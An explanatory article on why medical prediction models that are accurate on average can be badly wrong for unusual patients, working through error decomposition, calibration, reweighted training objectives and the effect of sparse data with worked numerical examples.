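# Why medical prediction models that are accurate on average can fail unusual patients

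## Average error, conditional error and sparse regions

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's measurements to estimate something, such as next month's blood pressure or the probability that a tumour is malignant. These models range from regression equations with half a dozen terms to large neural networks. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of new models at thousands a year. Their estimates inform decisions about patients' care. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as the commonly recommended threshold for choosing more extensive surgery.

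Developers usually train medical prediction models to minimize average error over many patients, and they usually report the models' quality as an average too. A model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong for patients who resemble few of those in its training data, partly because a small group of patients has little effect on the average. The rest of the explanation depends on where prediction errors come from, which researchers disagree about.

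### Patients as points in a space

A model's features are the measurements it uses. Riley and colleagues work with GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 people with a heart attack, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. Their model predicts death within 30 days from eight features: sex, age, high blood pressure, low blood pressure, a fast heartbeat, an earlier heart attack, one sign on the electrocardiogram, and systolic pressure. The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of feature values, and each patient's eight values define one point in it. A space with eight features can't be drawn on graph paper the way one with two can, but it still makes sense to ask which patients lie close together.

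*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), a monograph on predicting from similar cases, describes each patient's data as the result of two random draws. The first selects a patient with certain features from the population, and the second determines the patient's outcome, with probabilities that depend on those features.

Patients are not spread evenly across the feature space. The density at a point is the number of patients in the training population who lie near it, and a sparse region is a part of the space where density is low, so the training data contain few similar patients. Even eight features can produce sparse regions. If six of the heart-attack features take two values each, and age is divided into six bands and systolic pressure into five, there are 64 × 6 × 5 = 1,920 cells. An even spread of 40,830 patients would put about 21 in each cell, but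 real patients cluster, so some cells contain far more than 21 and others contain one or none. A dataset of 500 patients has only about one patient for every four cells.

The usual measure of prediction error is the squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the outcome, multiplied by itself. A blood pressure prediction that misses by 10 units scores 100, and one that misses by 20 scores 400, so large misses count disproportionately. For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction is a probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A predicted risk of death of 0.2 then scores 0.04 if the patient lives and 0.64 if the patient dies. The average of these scores is the Brier score.

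### How the average weighs patients

Fix one set of feature values and call it x. The conditional error at x is the expected squared error for patients with exactly those values. The population-average error is the expected squared error over all patients, in proportion to how common they are. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gets from one to the other by averaging in two stages, within each x and then across all x:

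population-average error = sum over all x of (share of patients at x) × (conditional error at x)

For continuous features such as age, an integral replaces the sum and the density replaces the share.

In an invented example, 97% of patients have a conditional error of 0.10 and the other 3% have one of 0.40, so the population average is 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.109. Doubling the error of the 3% to 0.80 raises the average only to 0.121. A developer who compares models by their averages may even prefer the one that is worse for unusual patients. A second model with an error of 0.08 for the common patients and 0.80 for the unusual ones averages 0.102, which is lower than the first model's 0.109, although its error for the unusual patients is twice as high.

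The weights also depend on the population rather than the model. If the original model is used in a specialist hospital where the unusual patients make up 30% of admissions, its average error becomes 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.19, even though its prediction for any given patient is the same. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons, noting that the average errors of two prediction rules can change with the mix of patients, so a ranking from one hospital may not hold in another.

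### Where the error at one point comes from

A large conditional error can go unnoticed in a weighted average. Explaining why the conditional error is large requires breaking it into its components.

The conditional mean at x is the true average outcome among patients with feature values x. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is their true risk. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* proves that no other prediction has a lower expected squared error. Even this prediction has some error, because patients with identical features can have different outcomes.

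Let Y be the outcome of a new patient with features x, m the mean of Y given x, and f the prediction at x from a model trained on one particular dataset. A different sample of the same size would have produced a different f, so let f̄ be the average of f over all the training sets the researchers might have drawn. The new patient's outcome and the training set are both random, and the conditional error averages over both while the features stay fixed at x.

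Add and subtract m inside the error, then square:

(Y − f)² = (Y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(Y − m)(m − f)

When we average over outcomes with the training set fixed, the m − f in the last term, the cross-term, is a constant. Y − m averages to zero because m is by definition the average of Y, so the cross-term vanishes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that this step requires the chance part of the new outcome to be independent of the training data. A patient who was already in the training set breaks this condition, which is one reason to test a model on patients who were not in its training data.

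The term (m − f)² still depends on which training set the researchers happened to get. Treat it the same way, this time adding and subtracting f̄:

(m − f)² = (m − f̄)² + (f̄ − f)² + 2(m − f̄)(f̄ − f)

Average over training sets. Here m − f̄ is the fixed number, and f̄ − f averages to zero because f̄ is the average of f. The cross-term vanishes again, and what is left is the decomposition that Louppe credits to Geman and colleagues, who published it in 1992 in work on neural networks:

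conditional error(x) = noise(x) + bias(x)² + variance(x)

Noise is the average of (Y − m)², the error that remains even if one knows the conditional mean m exactly. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, suggest thinking of it as the effect of unmeasured variables. It is therefore irreducible only for a given set of features, and adding a feature, such as the result of a new blood test, can lower it.

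Statistical bias is the gap m − f̄ between the conditional mean and the prediction averaged over many possible training sets. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is biased wherever the two differ, and adding more patients will not fix this. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot reproduce the conditional mean everywhere.

Variance is the average of (f̄ − f)², or how much the prediction for this patient would change if the model were trained on another sample of the same size. Riley and colleagues describe these alternative models as a multiverse and estimate its spread by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample from their data, with replacement, rebuild the model from scratch, and repeat. When they did this 500 times with the full heart-attack dataset, the rebuilt models gave risks between 0.15 and 0.25 for a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.2. When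 they cut the dataset to 500 patients, the risks for such a patient ranged from about 0 to 0.8. Most clinical models return a single number without an uncertainty interval, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, so a doctor who reads "20%" on a screen normally can't see this variation.

Two invented patients show how the parts add up. Let the outcome be systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury.

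| | Noise | Bias squared | Variance | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 100 | 4 | 1 | 105 |
| Unusual patient | 100 | 64 | 36 | 200 |

For the typical patient, the average model is off by 2 millimetres, and individual models scatter around that average by about 1 millimetre. For the unusual patient, the figures are 8 and 6. The squared error that a better model could remove therefore rises from 5 to 100, a factor of twenty. The total squared error less than doubles, from 105 to 200, because both totals include 100 of noise that no model can remove. If unusual patients are 3% of the population, the average squared error is 107.85, close to the floor of 100 set by the noise.

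Another patient might have noise of 195, squared bias of 4 and variance of 1. The conditional error is again 200, but the model estimates this patient's expected outcome as accurately as it does the typical patient's. Better training or a larger sample could remove at most 5 of the 200, so two patients with the same conditional error can need different remedies.

### One noise term or many

The decomposition often appears in a shorter form. *An N-of-1 Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem for Precision Medicine* (Fard, Azhir and colleagues, 2025) gives expected squared error as squared bias plus variance plus σ², with a single σ² for the irreducible noise. All three terms vary from patient to patient, but the formula doesn't show this, so a reader could easily mistake noise for a constant, and bias and variance for properties of the model as a whole. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin,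 Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) writes the noise as a function of the input. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) combines both identities by writing total error as the integral, over all x, of the density at x times the sum of noise, squared bias and variance at x.

Fard and colleagues argue that the conditional error "tends to spike" for patients in sparse regions. That may well be right, but it does not follow from either form of the formula. Density sets the weights in the population average but does not appear in the error at a single point. For the conditional error to rise as patients become rarer, at least one of its three parts must rise, and a rise in any of them needs its own explanation. Variance plausibly rises because there are fewer neighbours. But there is no general reason for noise to follow density, and it could just as well be lower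 among unusual patients.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome with true risk p, the noise is p(1 − p), which is the average squared error of a model that predicts p itself. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability p, and p² if it does not, which has probability 1 − p. The average is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

Even a prediction that equals a patient's true risk has a sizeable expected squared error, which depends on that risk. Hoessly calculates in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) that it is 0.25 for a patient with a risk of one half and 0.09 for a patient with a risk of one in ten. If the prediction differs from the true risk, the expected error rises by the square of the difference, whatever the risk, so being wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01.

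A patient with a true risk of 0.1 and a predicted risk of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.13. A patient whose true and predicted risks are both 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, almost twice as high, even though the prediction is perfect. Hoessly finds the same pattern in simulated populations. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.167 when true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but predictions that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.064 in a population whose risks were mostly far from one half. A higher squared error in older or sicker patients therefore doesn't show that a model predicts worse for them, because their true risks may simply lie closer to one half. Subtracting the part of the error that comes from the randomness of outcomes would settle the question, but that requires knowing each patient's true risk, and we can observe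 only whether the event happened.

The decomposition of error into a sum of three parts also applies only to squared error. Baygin and colleagues note that no single three-part decomposition is generally accepted for classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Louppe gives a counterintuitive example in which reducing the models' variance can make misclassification more frequent. If their average predicted probability for a patient falls on the wrong side of 50%, more of them can then make the same mistake.

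### Two summary measures: AUC and calibration

Medical papers more often report two other measures, both of which describe groups. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the model's AUC, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for more extensive surgery.

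The AUC also barely reflects changes in one person's predicted risk. In Riley and colleagues' sample of 500, where individual risks varied so widely, 95% of the rebuilt models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six features, and got AUCs from 0.81 to 0.84. Logistic regression gave one patient a risk of 0.36, while a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, gave the same patient a risk of 0.03. Some of that gap reflects the random forest's poor calibration. But two versions of logistic regression, both with an AUC of 0.84, gave another patient risks of 0.011 and 0.028, on opposite sides of the 0.02 threshold that the researchers used to classify patients.

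Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies with which outcomes occur. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In a validation on 894 women, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more cancers occurred than its predicted probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, from least to most strict. The first requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate. The second also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The third requires the event rate to match each predicted risk, so that 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The fourth requires agreement for every combination of feature values, which means the prediction must equal the conditional mean at every point of the feature space. Van Calster and colleagues call this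 fourth level "practically unachievable".

Errors for unusual patients can go unnoticed in the step between the last two levels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient in a group. Of these patients, 97% are common patients with a true risk of 19%, and 3% are unusual patients with a true risk of 52%. The event rate in the whole group is 19.99%. A calibration plot, which sorts patients by predicted risk, would show an almost perfect match, even though the model understates the risk of the unusual patients by more than half.

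### Four things that "rare" can mean

Writers on this subject cause confusion by using "rare" loosely. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) opens with a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of an antibiotic for acne. The hospital's warning system, trained mostly on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and injury, never raised an alert. In this case, the cause was rare. The paper's mathematics instead treats rare cases as a small cluster that makes up well under 1% of patients, and the paper later describes them as distant outliers in the feature space. But a cluster can be small without being distant, and can even lie directly on top of a large one.

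Sparse regions are combinations of feature values that few patients have. They overlap only partly with minority groups, which are defined by a shared characteristic such as being over 85 or having a particular ethnic background. Many members of a minority have feature values similar to everyone else's, while a member of the largest group can have a combination of ordinary values that almost nobody shares. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* checks predictions for subgroups, defined by a single variable, separately from predictions for individuals, defined by a whole pattern of values. It reports that instability is often severe at the individual level, so a model can pass a subgroup check and still be unreliable for particular people in that subgroup.

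Whether patients form a sparse region also depends on what the hospital measures. Azhir and colleagues mention a mutation in the gene EGFR, carried by 10 to 15% of Western patients with the most common type of lung cancer. Close to 70% of carriers respond to a certain class of drugs, compared with 10% of unselected patients. If the features include the genetic test, carriers have their own region, which is not especially sparse. Without the test, they fall in the same region as other patients, and the model is wrong about them even though there is plenty of data there.

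An outcome Y can be rare even when a patient's features x are common. Only 7% of the heart-attack patients died, but a patient who dies may have ordinary features and resemble thousands of others. Rare outcomes, which machine-learning papers discuss as class imbalance, can also make a low average error misleading. If an event happens to 1% of patients, a model that predicts a 1% risk for everyone has an average squared error of only about 0.01, but its AUC is 0.5, so it cannot tell which patients are at higher risk.

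Finally, a patient may lie outside the range of the training data, such as a 95-year-old when the model was built on people aged 18 to 80. Within the range, patients on either side constrain the prediction to some extent, even where data are sparse. Outside it, only the form of the model determines the prediction. Predictions can also be unreliable just inside the range. When Louppe fitted very flexible curves to simulated data, both bias and variance were high at the boundaries. Checking each feature separately can miss these patients, because every value can be within range even if the combination never occurs in the data. An atypicality score, which uses an estimated density or a distance to rate how unlike the training data a patient is, can flag both these patients and those in sparse regions, but it can't detect a rare outcome or a missing genetic test.

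### Four views of the failure

Researchers explain large errors in unusual patients in four main ways. Azhir and colleagues blame the averaged training objective, which weights patients by frequency and so fits common patients at the expense of others. They call the result the "average patient fallacy". A second explanation, drawn from Riley and colleagues' work, is variance, because the prediction is based on too few similar patients. This shortage can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the prediction. Chen and colleagues emphasise noise, which stays high when information is missing or when the same features are less informative for some patients than for others. The most sceptical view is that no model can be guaranteed accurate for one person, because each person has a single outcome and their true risk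 is never recorded.

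## The view that the averaged objective is at fault

Training a model means searching for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that give the lowest expected loss. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, for example by its squared error, and the expected loss is an average that weights each kind of patient by how common it is. Azhir and colleagues think this is the wrong quantity to minimize in medicine, where prevalence is "a poor proxy for importance". A patient with an unusual disease may have the most to lose from a wrong prediction, and doctors owe that patient the same care as anyone else.

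Fard and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, compare today's models with the old practice of dosing drugs for an "average man". That practice gave frail patients too much and robust ones too little, until pharmacologists began to adjust doses for weight and later for genes. A similar practice survives in cardiac units, which still calculate some patients' heart output from one assumed value for oxygen consumption, whatever the patient's size, age or sex.

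The argument is older than the phrase "average patient fallacy". *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates it with exam scores. If most applicants hire tutors, retake the test and report only their best score, while a minority do not, the same score means different things in the two populations. A single classifier will then fit the majority "if it cannot simultaneously fit both populations optimally". Azhir and colleagues leave out that condition, and most of the dispute depends on whether it holds.

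### The mathematical argument

Azhir and colleagues picture patients as two clusters in the feature space:

P(x) = (1 − π) × N(μ_common, Σ_common) + π × N(μ_rare, Σ_rare)

Here P(x) is the density at x, each N is a normal distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and π is the share of rare patients.

The next step concerns gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, and training moves the parameters in small steps against the average gradient. According to the paper, rare patients necessarily have little influence on those steps:

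size of rare gradient ≤ π/(1 − π) × size of common gradient

If π is 0.005, the factor is 1/199. The paper concludes that training ends near θ_common + ε(π), where θ_common is the best fit to the common patients alone and the correction ε(π) shrinks to zero as π does. It proves neither claim.

The mixture also describes only patients' features, not their outcomes. Two distant clusters could have the same relationship between features and outcome. One formula would then fit both, and data on common patients would improve predictions for rare ones. Fitting one cluster conflicts with fitting the other only if the relationship differs between them and the model can't represent the difference.

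The rest of the paper's support for this view comes from clinical vignettes. Besides the antibiotic reaction and the EGFR mutation, the paper describes giant cell myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart that can kill quickly, and retinal vasculitis, which a program that screens for diabetic eye disease might miss. These examples illustrate the argument but do not measure any model's failure. For the eye disease, the paper cites a sensitivity of 87.2% on ordinary diabetic cases but gives no figure for vasculitis. On their laboratory's website, Azhir and colleagues mention accuracies of 95% for typical cases and 60% for rare ones, but only as a hypothetical. Some of the vignettes also have other explanations. For example, a program trained only to grade diabetic eye disease cannot give vasculitis as an answer, so changing the weights would not help it detect vasculitis.

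### One prediction for two groups

The argument does hold for some misspecified models, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95% of patients have a true mean outcome of 100 and 5% have a true mean of 120. The records contain a marker that tells the groups apart, but the model's form allows only one prediction, c, for everyone. Call the squared gap between the prediction and a group's true mean that group's excess squared error, since it comes on top of the noise. The average excess is

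0.95 × (c − 100)² + 0.05 × (c − 120)²

and it is lowest at c = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101. The excess is then 1 for the common patients and 361 for the rare ones, with an average of 19. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the best prediction is 110. Both groups then have an excess of 100, and so does the average patient.

In this model, the fit does approach the common-patient fit as the rare share shrinks. With a rare share of 1%, the best prediction is 100.2 and the rare patients' excess is 392, close to the 400 they would have if the developer had left them out of the data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) work through a general form of the same example and prove a theorem that covers many more models. The theorem shows that when the minority's loss has small enough gradients and curvature, each solution fitted to everyone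 lies close to one fitted to the majority alone. This justifies Azhir and colleagues' limit under conditions that their paper does not state.

If the records didn't include the marker, 101 would be the conditional mean and the average excess of 19 would be noise. The missing information would then be at fault, as it is with the EGFR mutation when the records lack a genetic test.

Models in use are rarely as crude as a single number, but many have forms that force a similar compromise. A generalized additive model, for instance, adds up one curve per feature, so the effect of one feature cannot depend on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off, but the additive model averages the two patterns into one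 curve. A medical model of this type would make the same mistake if a drug's effect reversed in the few patients with a certain kidney disease.

### Clinical weights and a floor

Azhir and colleagues propose to change the objective. Their modified version minimizes

average loss of common patients + λ × average loss of rare patients

on the condition that performance for common patients stays above a baseline chosen in advance. The floor is there to prevent a "reverse" fallacy, in which developers sacrifice common patients to rare ones.

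Each average is taken within one group, so λ = 1 already gives the groups equal weight. Ordinary training corresponds to λ = π/(1 − π), which is 1/19 in the invented example. The paper's illustrative values are 2 and 10. The table applies them to the example, along with a floor that caps the common patients' excess at 25.

| Objective | Prediction | Excess, common | Excess, rare | Average excess |
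|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (λ = 1/19) | 101 | 1 | 361 | 19 |
| λ = 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| λ = 2 | 113.3 | 178 | 44 | 171 |
| λ = 10 | 118.2 | 331 | 3 | 314 |
| Any λ above 1/3, with the floor | 105 | 25 | 225 | 35 |

With λ = 10, the common patients do almost as badly as the rare ones did under ordinary training, and there are nineteen times as many common patients. With the floor in place, every λ above 1/3 gives the same prediction, 105. Azhir and colleagues want clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists to choose λ by consensus, and they want anyone who would set it near zero to justify that choice. In this example, choosing 2 rather than 10 would not change the prediction because of the floor.

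The paper also gives a broader version, in which each patient's loss has a weight w(x, y) built from a baseline plus terms for mortality risk, discovery value and equity. Because this weight can depend on the outcome y as well as the features x, it can distort the predicted risks. Suppose patients with certain features have a 10% risk of death, and the developer gives errors on those who die ten times the weight of errors on those who survive. The prediction with the lowest weighted squared error is then (10 × 0.1)/(10 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 53%. An alarm trained with this weighting would catch more deaths, but a doctor who read 53% as the patient's risk would overestimate it about fivefold.

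To monitor models in use, Azhir and colleagues propose the Rare Case Performance Gap, which is performance for common patients minus performance for rare ones. The gap also shrinks when the model performs worse for common patients. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) warns that equalizing error rates may require raising the error of the easier group without lowering that of the harder one, and recommends minimizing the largest group error instead. Azhir and colleagues also propose the Rare-Case Calibration Error, which compares the model's confidence with how often it is right among rare patients. This is the right comparison, but it needs many rare patients, since fifty spread over ten levels of confidence leave an average of five per level. Tests of reweighting and of training for the worst-off group have had mixed results.

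### Frequency and the duty to each patient

In one sense, the ordinary average treats patients equally, because each patient's error counts once, however common their condition. Setting λ = 1 in the example gives each rare patient's error nineteen times the weight of a common patient's, which needs justification.

One justification for this view is that some errors do more harm than others. Missing giant cell myocarditis can kill a patient, while many other errors do little damage. But this is a reason to weight errors by harm, and it applies equally to common diseases that kill. It is also hard to present as a rejection of utilitarianism, because a utilitarian would weight errors by harm too. Azhir and colleagues describe classical machine learning as utilitarian.

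A different justification is that nobody should be left with a very bad prediction, even if preventing it makes other people's predictions worse. In the example, changing the prediction from 101 to 110 cuts the error from 19 units to 10 for five patients in a hundred, and raises it from 1 unit to 10 for the other ninety-five. Some people would accept that exchange and others wouldn't, and they can't settle the disagreement with a mathematical proof.

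Rarity alone is the weakest of the possible reasons, but Azhir and colleagues build it into a Rarity Index, which divides a clinical utility score by prevalence. They suggest explicit monitoring for conditions whose index exceeds a threshold such as 100. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 exceeds that threshold with a utility score just over 0.01, while a disease that affects one in ten needs a utility score over 10.

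Health systems have faced a similar question about expensive drugs for rare diseases. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* recounts that in 2004 NICE, which advises England's health service on what to fund, put the question to a council of citizens. Most members favoured treating drugs for very rare diseases differently, but they did not think rarity alone justified higher prices, and they considered severity and threat to life more important. *The relative importance of severity and rarity criteria in health resource allocation*, a review of reviews, found that severity carried more weight than rarity in 21 of the 25 studies that considered both. Funding decisions differ from training objectives, but weighting patients by severity would be easier to defend than weighting them by inverse prevalence.

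Azhir and colleagues accept averages for vaccination programmes, emergency triage and routine screening. They object only where the stakes are high, the potential for discovery is large, or the health system has underserved the patients.

### When the model can fit both groups

If the model can use the marker, its best predictions are 100 for common patients and 120 for rare ones, and both excesses are zero. They stay at zero whether the rare group makes up 5% of patients or 0.005%, and whether the developer weights it by one or by a thousand.

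The general argument is short. Let m(x) be the conditional mean at x and f(x) the prediction. Apart from noise, the expected squared error is a sum over all x of

(share of patients at x) × (weight at x) × (f(x) − m(x))²

No term can be negative, and setting f(x) = m(x) makes every term zero. If the model can represent m, the minimizer equals m wherever both the density and the weight are positive. The weights change how much a difference between f and m would add to the objective, but at the minimum there is no such difference. This argument requires weights that depend only on features, unlike the weight on deaths above, and it doesn't apply to patients who are entirely absent from the population the model learns from.

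Weighting some patients more heavily in training matters mainly when the model cannot represent the true relationship. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to Shimodaira's work in 2000 on models trained on one population and used on another. If the true relationship is a curve and the model can only draw straight lines, the best line depends on which patients are most common, so the weights change it. If the model can draw the curve, with unlimited data it will learn the curve with or without weights. The paper extends the result to a family of much more flexible models and finds that weights matter there too when the model cannot represent the true relationship.

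The limit that Azhir and colleagues claim fails in this case, because the best prediction for rare patients stays at 120 for any positive π instead of moving towards 100 as π shrinks. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bachoc and colleagues, which requires the majority's loss to curve in every direction near its optimum. Here the majority's loss is flat in one direction, since changing the prediction for rare patients doesn't affect the loss on common ones.

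The paper's mixture is an awkward choice for its argument because it places rare patients far from common ones in the feature space, which makes the groups easy to tell apart. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study two groups whose features have the same distribution but whose outcomes follow different rules. They call this the worst case because a flexible model might distinguish groups with different features and in effect model them separately.

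### The gradient inequality at the optimum

The inequality also fails at the end of training, when it matters most. When the average loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, so the two groups' gradients must cancel after each is multiplied by the group's share of patients. In the example with a single prediction of 101, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (101 − 100) = 2 for the common group and 2 × (101 − 120) = −38 for the rare group. Multiplying these by 0.95 and 0.05 gives 1.9 and −1.9.

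The rare group's mean gradient is therefore nineteen times the common group's. In general the ratio is (1 − π)/π, the inverse of the factor in the paper, so the rarer the group, the larger its relative mean gradient. For the inequality to hold, 38 would have to be no more than 2/19. The inequality still fails if each mean gradient is first multiplied by its group's share, because the two contributions are then equal. When the model can fit both groups, the inequality holds at the optimum only because both mean gradients are zero.

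The paper's intuition is sounder far from the optimum. If training starts at a prediction of 200, the slopes are 200 and 160, and the weighted contributions are 190 and 8, so the common patients almost entirely determine the first steps. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under strong imbalance, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss in nearly all of the parameter space. The exceptions lie close to the majority's own solutions, where training favours the minority.

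### Why frequency still matters in practice

The result for models that can represent the truth assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the expected loss, with no penalties and unlimited data. Real training meets none of these conditions, and each departure makes the model's accuracy for a type of patient again depend partly on how common that type is.

Developers often regularize a model by penalizing large parameters, so that it doesn't fit chance patterns. Suppose the model already predicts 100 for common patients and must learn an extra term b to reach 120 for rare ones, with a penalty of 0.05 × b². If π is the share of patients who are rare, minimizing π(20 − b)² + 0.05b² gives b = 20π/(π + 0.05). When rare patients are 5% of the total, b is 10 and their prediction is 110. When they are 0.5%, b is 1.8 and their prediction is 101.8, even though the model could represent 120.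 As π falls, b tends to zero, as Azhir and colleagues say it should. The effect fades if the developer relaxes the penalty as data accumulate.

Stopping training early has a similar result. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) explains why neural networks learn rare classes later than common ones, and in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) the networks' detection rate for the rare class fell to zero before it recovered. Both papers concern rare outcomes rather than sparse regions, but Bachoc and colleagues also tested a group defined by a feature, the bluish 3% of a set of satellite images. Accuracy took 45% longer to reach 90% on that group than it did overall. In census data where high-income women made up 3% of the training set, the delay was 416%. A developer who stops when overall accuracy looks good may stop before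 the model has learned much about such a group. Larger networks had shorter delays in their image experiments. None of the data were medical.

In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove that, under reasonable conditions, a model from ordinary training is nearly calibrated within groups if its loss is close to the best possible. The model can still make large errors on a very small group, because that group barely affects the average loss.

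Even when a model has the right form and is fully trained, a small sample limits how accurately it can predict outcomes for a small group. In a sample of 200 patients, a group with a 5% share has about ten members. If the noise in each outcome has a variance of 100, the average of the group's outcomes has a variance of 10, compared with about 0.5 for the other 190 patients. Giving each of the ten patients' errors nineteen times the weight does not make the group's average more precise. Weighting can even make predictions less precise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when a model can represent the true relationship, unweighted fitting needs less data than weighted fitting to predict well in a population with a different mix of patients.

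## The view that there are too few similar patients

On this view, models fail unusual patients mainly because the training data include too few people like them, and reweighting cannot fix that shortage. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) call it a paradox that rarer patients stand to gain the most from personalized predictions but usually get more uncertain ones than the average patient.

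The harm from a shortage of similar patients depends on how a model combines patients' data. A fitted line uses everyone in the dataset for every prediction, while a local average uses only patients similar to the one in question.

### A fitted line far from most of its data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 patients with a mean age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and fits a straight line to predict blood pressure from age. (These patients are invented, and their ages follow a bell curve.) Write σ² for the noise, ȳ for the average blood pressure, x̄ for the mean age and b for the fitted slope. The prediction at age x is

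ȳ + b × (x − x̄)

Both ȳ and b would differ in another sample. The variance of ȳ is σ²/n, where n is the number of patients. The variance of b is σ²/S, where S is the total squared spread, the sum of every patient's squared distance from the mean age. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up:

variance at x = σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

A small error in the slope does no harm at the mean age, but it grows with every year of distance from it.

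Here S is 1,000 × 10² = 100,000. At age 60 the second term is zero and the variance is σ²/1,000, so the prediction is as precise as the average of 1,000 patients aged exactly 60. At 95 the bracket is 0.001 + 35²/100,000 = 0.01325, so the prediction is as precise as the average of about 75 patients aged exactly 95, even though a sample like this one would usually contain nobody aged 95 or over.

### Averaging only the nearest patients

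A more cautious developer might predict a patient's blood pressure by averaging the blood pressures of patients within 2.5 years of that patient's age. The table compares the two methods.

| Age | Line: equivalent number of patients | Local average: expected number in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 197 |
| 70 | 500 | 121 |
| 80 | 200 | 28 |
| 95 | 75 | 0.5 |

The window around age 95 contains 0.5 patients on average, so it is empty in about six samples out of ten, and the method then gives no prediction. The developer would need about 400,000 patients in total to expect 197 in that window, as at age 60.

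The general rule follows from counting. If density is the share of patients per year of age, the window holds about n × density × width patients, so the variance of their average is about

σ²/(n × density × width)

For a fixed window, the local variance is therefore proportional to 1/(n × density). Halving the density around a patient doubles the variance of that patient's prediction, just as halving the whole dataset would. The same rule holds with several features, except that the window has a volume instead of a width.

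The developer could instead take the 50 patients nearest in age, however far away they are. *Nearest neighbor empirical processes* (2021) notes that this method widens the neighbourhood where data are sparse, so that in large samples the variance no longer depends on density. In the example, the variance is σ²/50 at every age. The 50 patients nearest to age 60 span little more than a year, but those nearest to age 95 reach down to about 76 and have a mean age of about 81. The method therefore gives a 95-year-old the average blood pressure of people who are, on average, about 14 years younger.

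The shortage of patients near age 95 now causes bias, because the prediction has to average in younger patients. If blood pressure rises by 0.5 millimetres of mercury per year of age and the noise variance is 100, a prediction at 95 from the fifty nearest patients has a variance of 2 and a squared bias of about 52. Using only the ten nearest, whose mean age is about 86.5, raises the variance to 10 but cuts the squared bias to about 18, so the sum of the two falls from about 54 to 28. At age 60, where the effects of older and younger neighbours cancel out, using fifty patients gives a sum of about 2.

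*Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) proposes choosing the number of neighbours in this spirit, by counting the training points within a fixed distance and using fewer neighbours where the count is low. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the number that balances squared bias against variance, and it too depends on n × density. If the conditional mean can't change faster than some fixed rate, and d is the number of features, the bound on the two errors together is proportional, apart from logarithms, to

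(n × density)^(−2/(2 + d))

A hundredfold drop in density multiplies this bound by about 22 with one feature, but by only 2.5 with eight. With eight features, though, even a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the bound by no more than a factor of 2.5.

Splitting the error into bias and variance is therefore not enough to identify its cause. In *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025), the density of the data appears in the variance term of one error bound and in the bias term of the bound for nearest neighbours. A large bias in a sparse region may mean that the model has the wrong form, or that the method had to use distant patients because there were no close ones.

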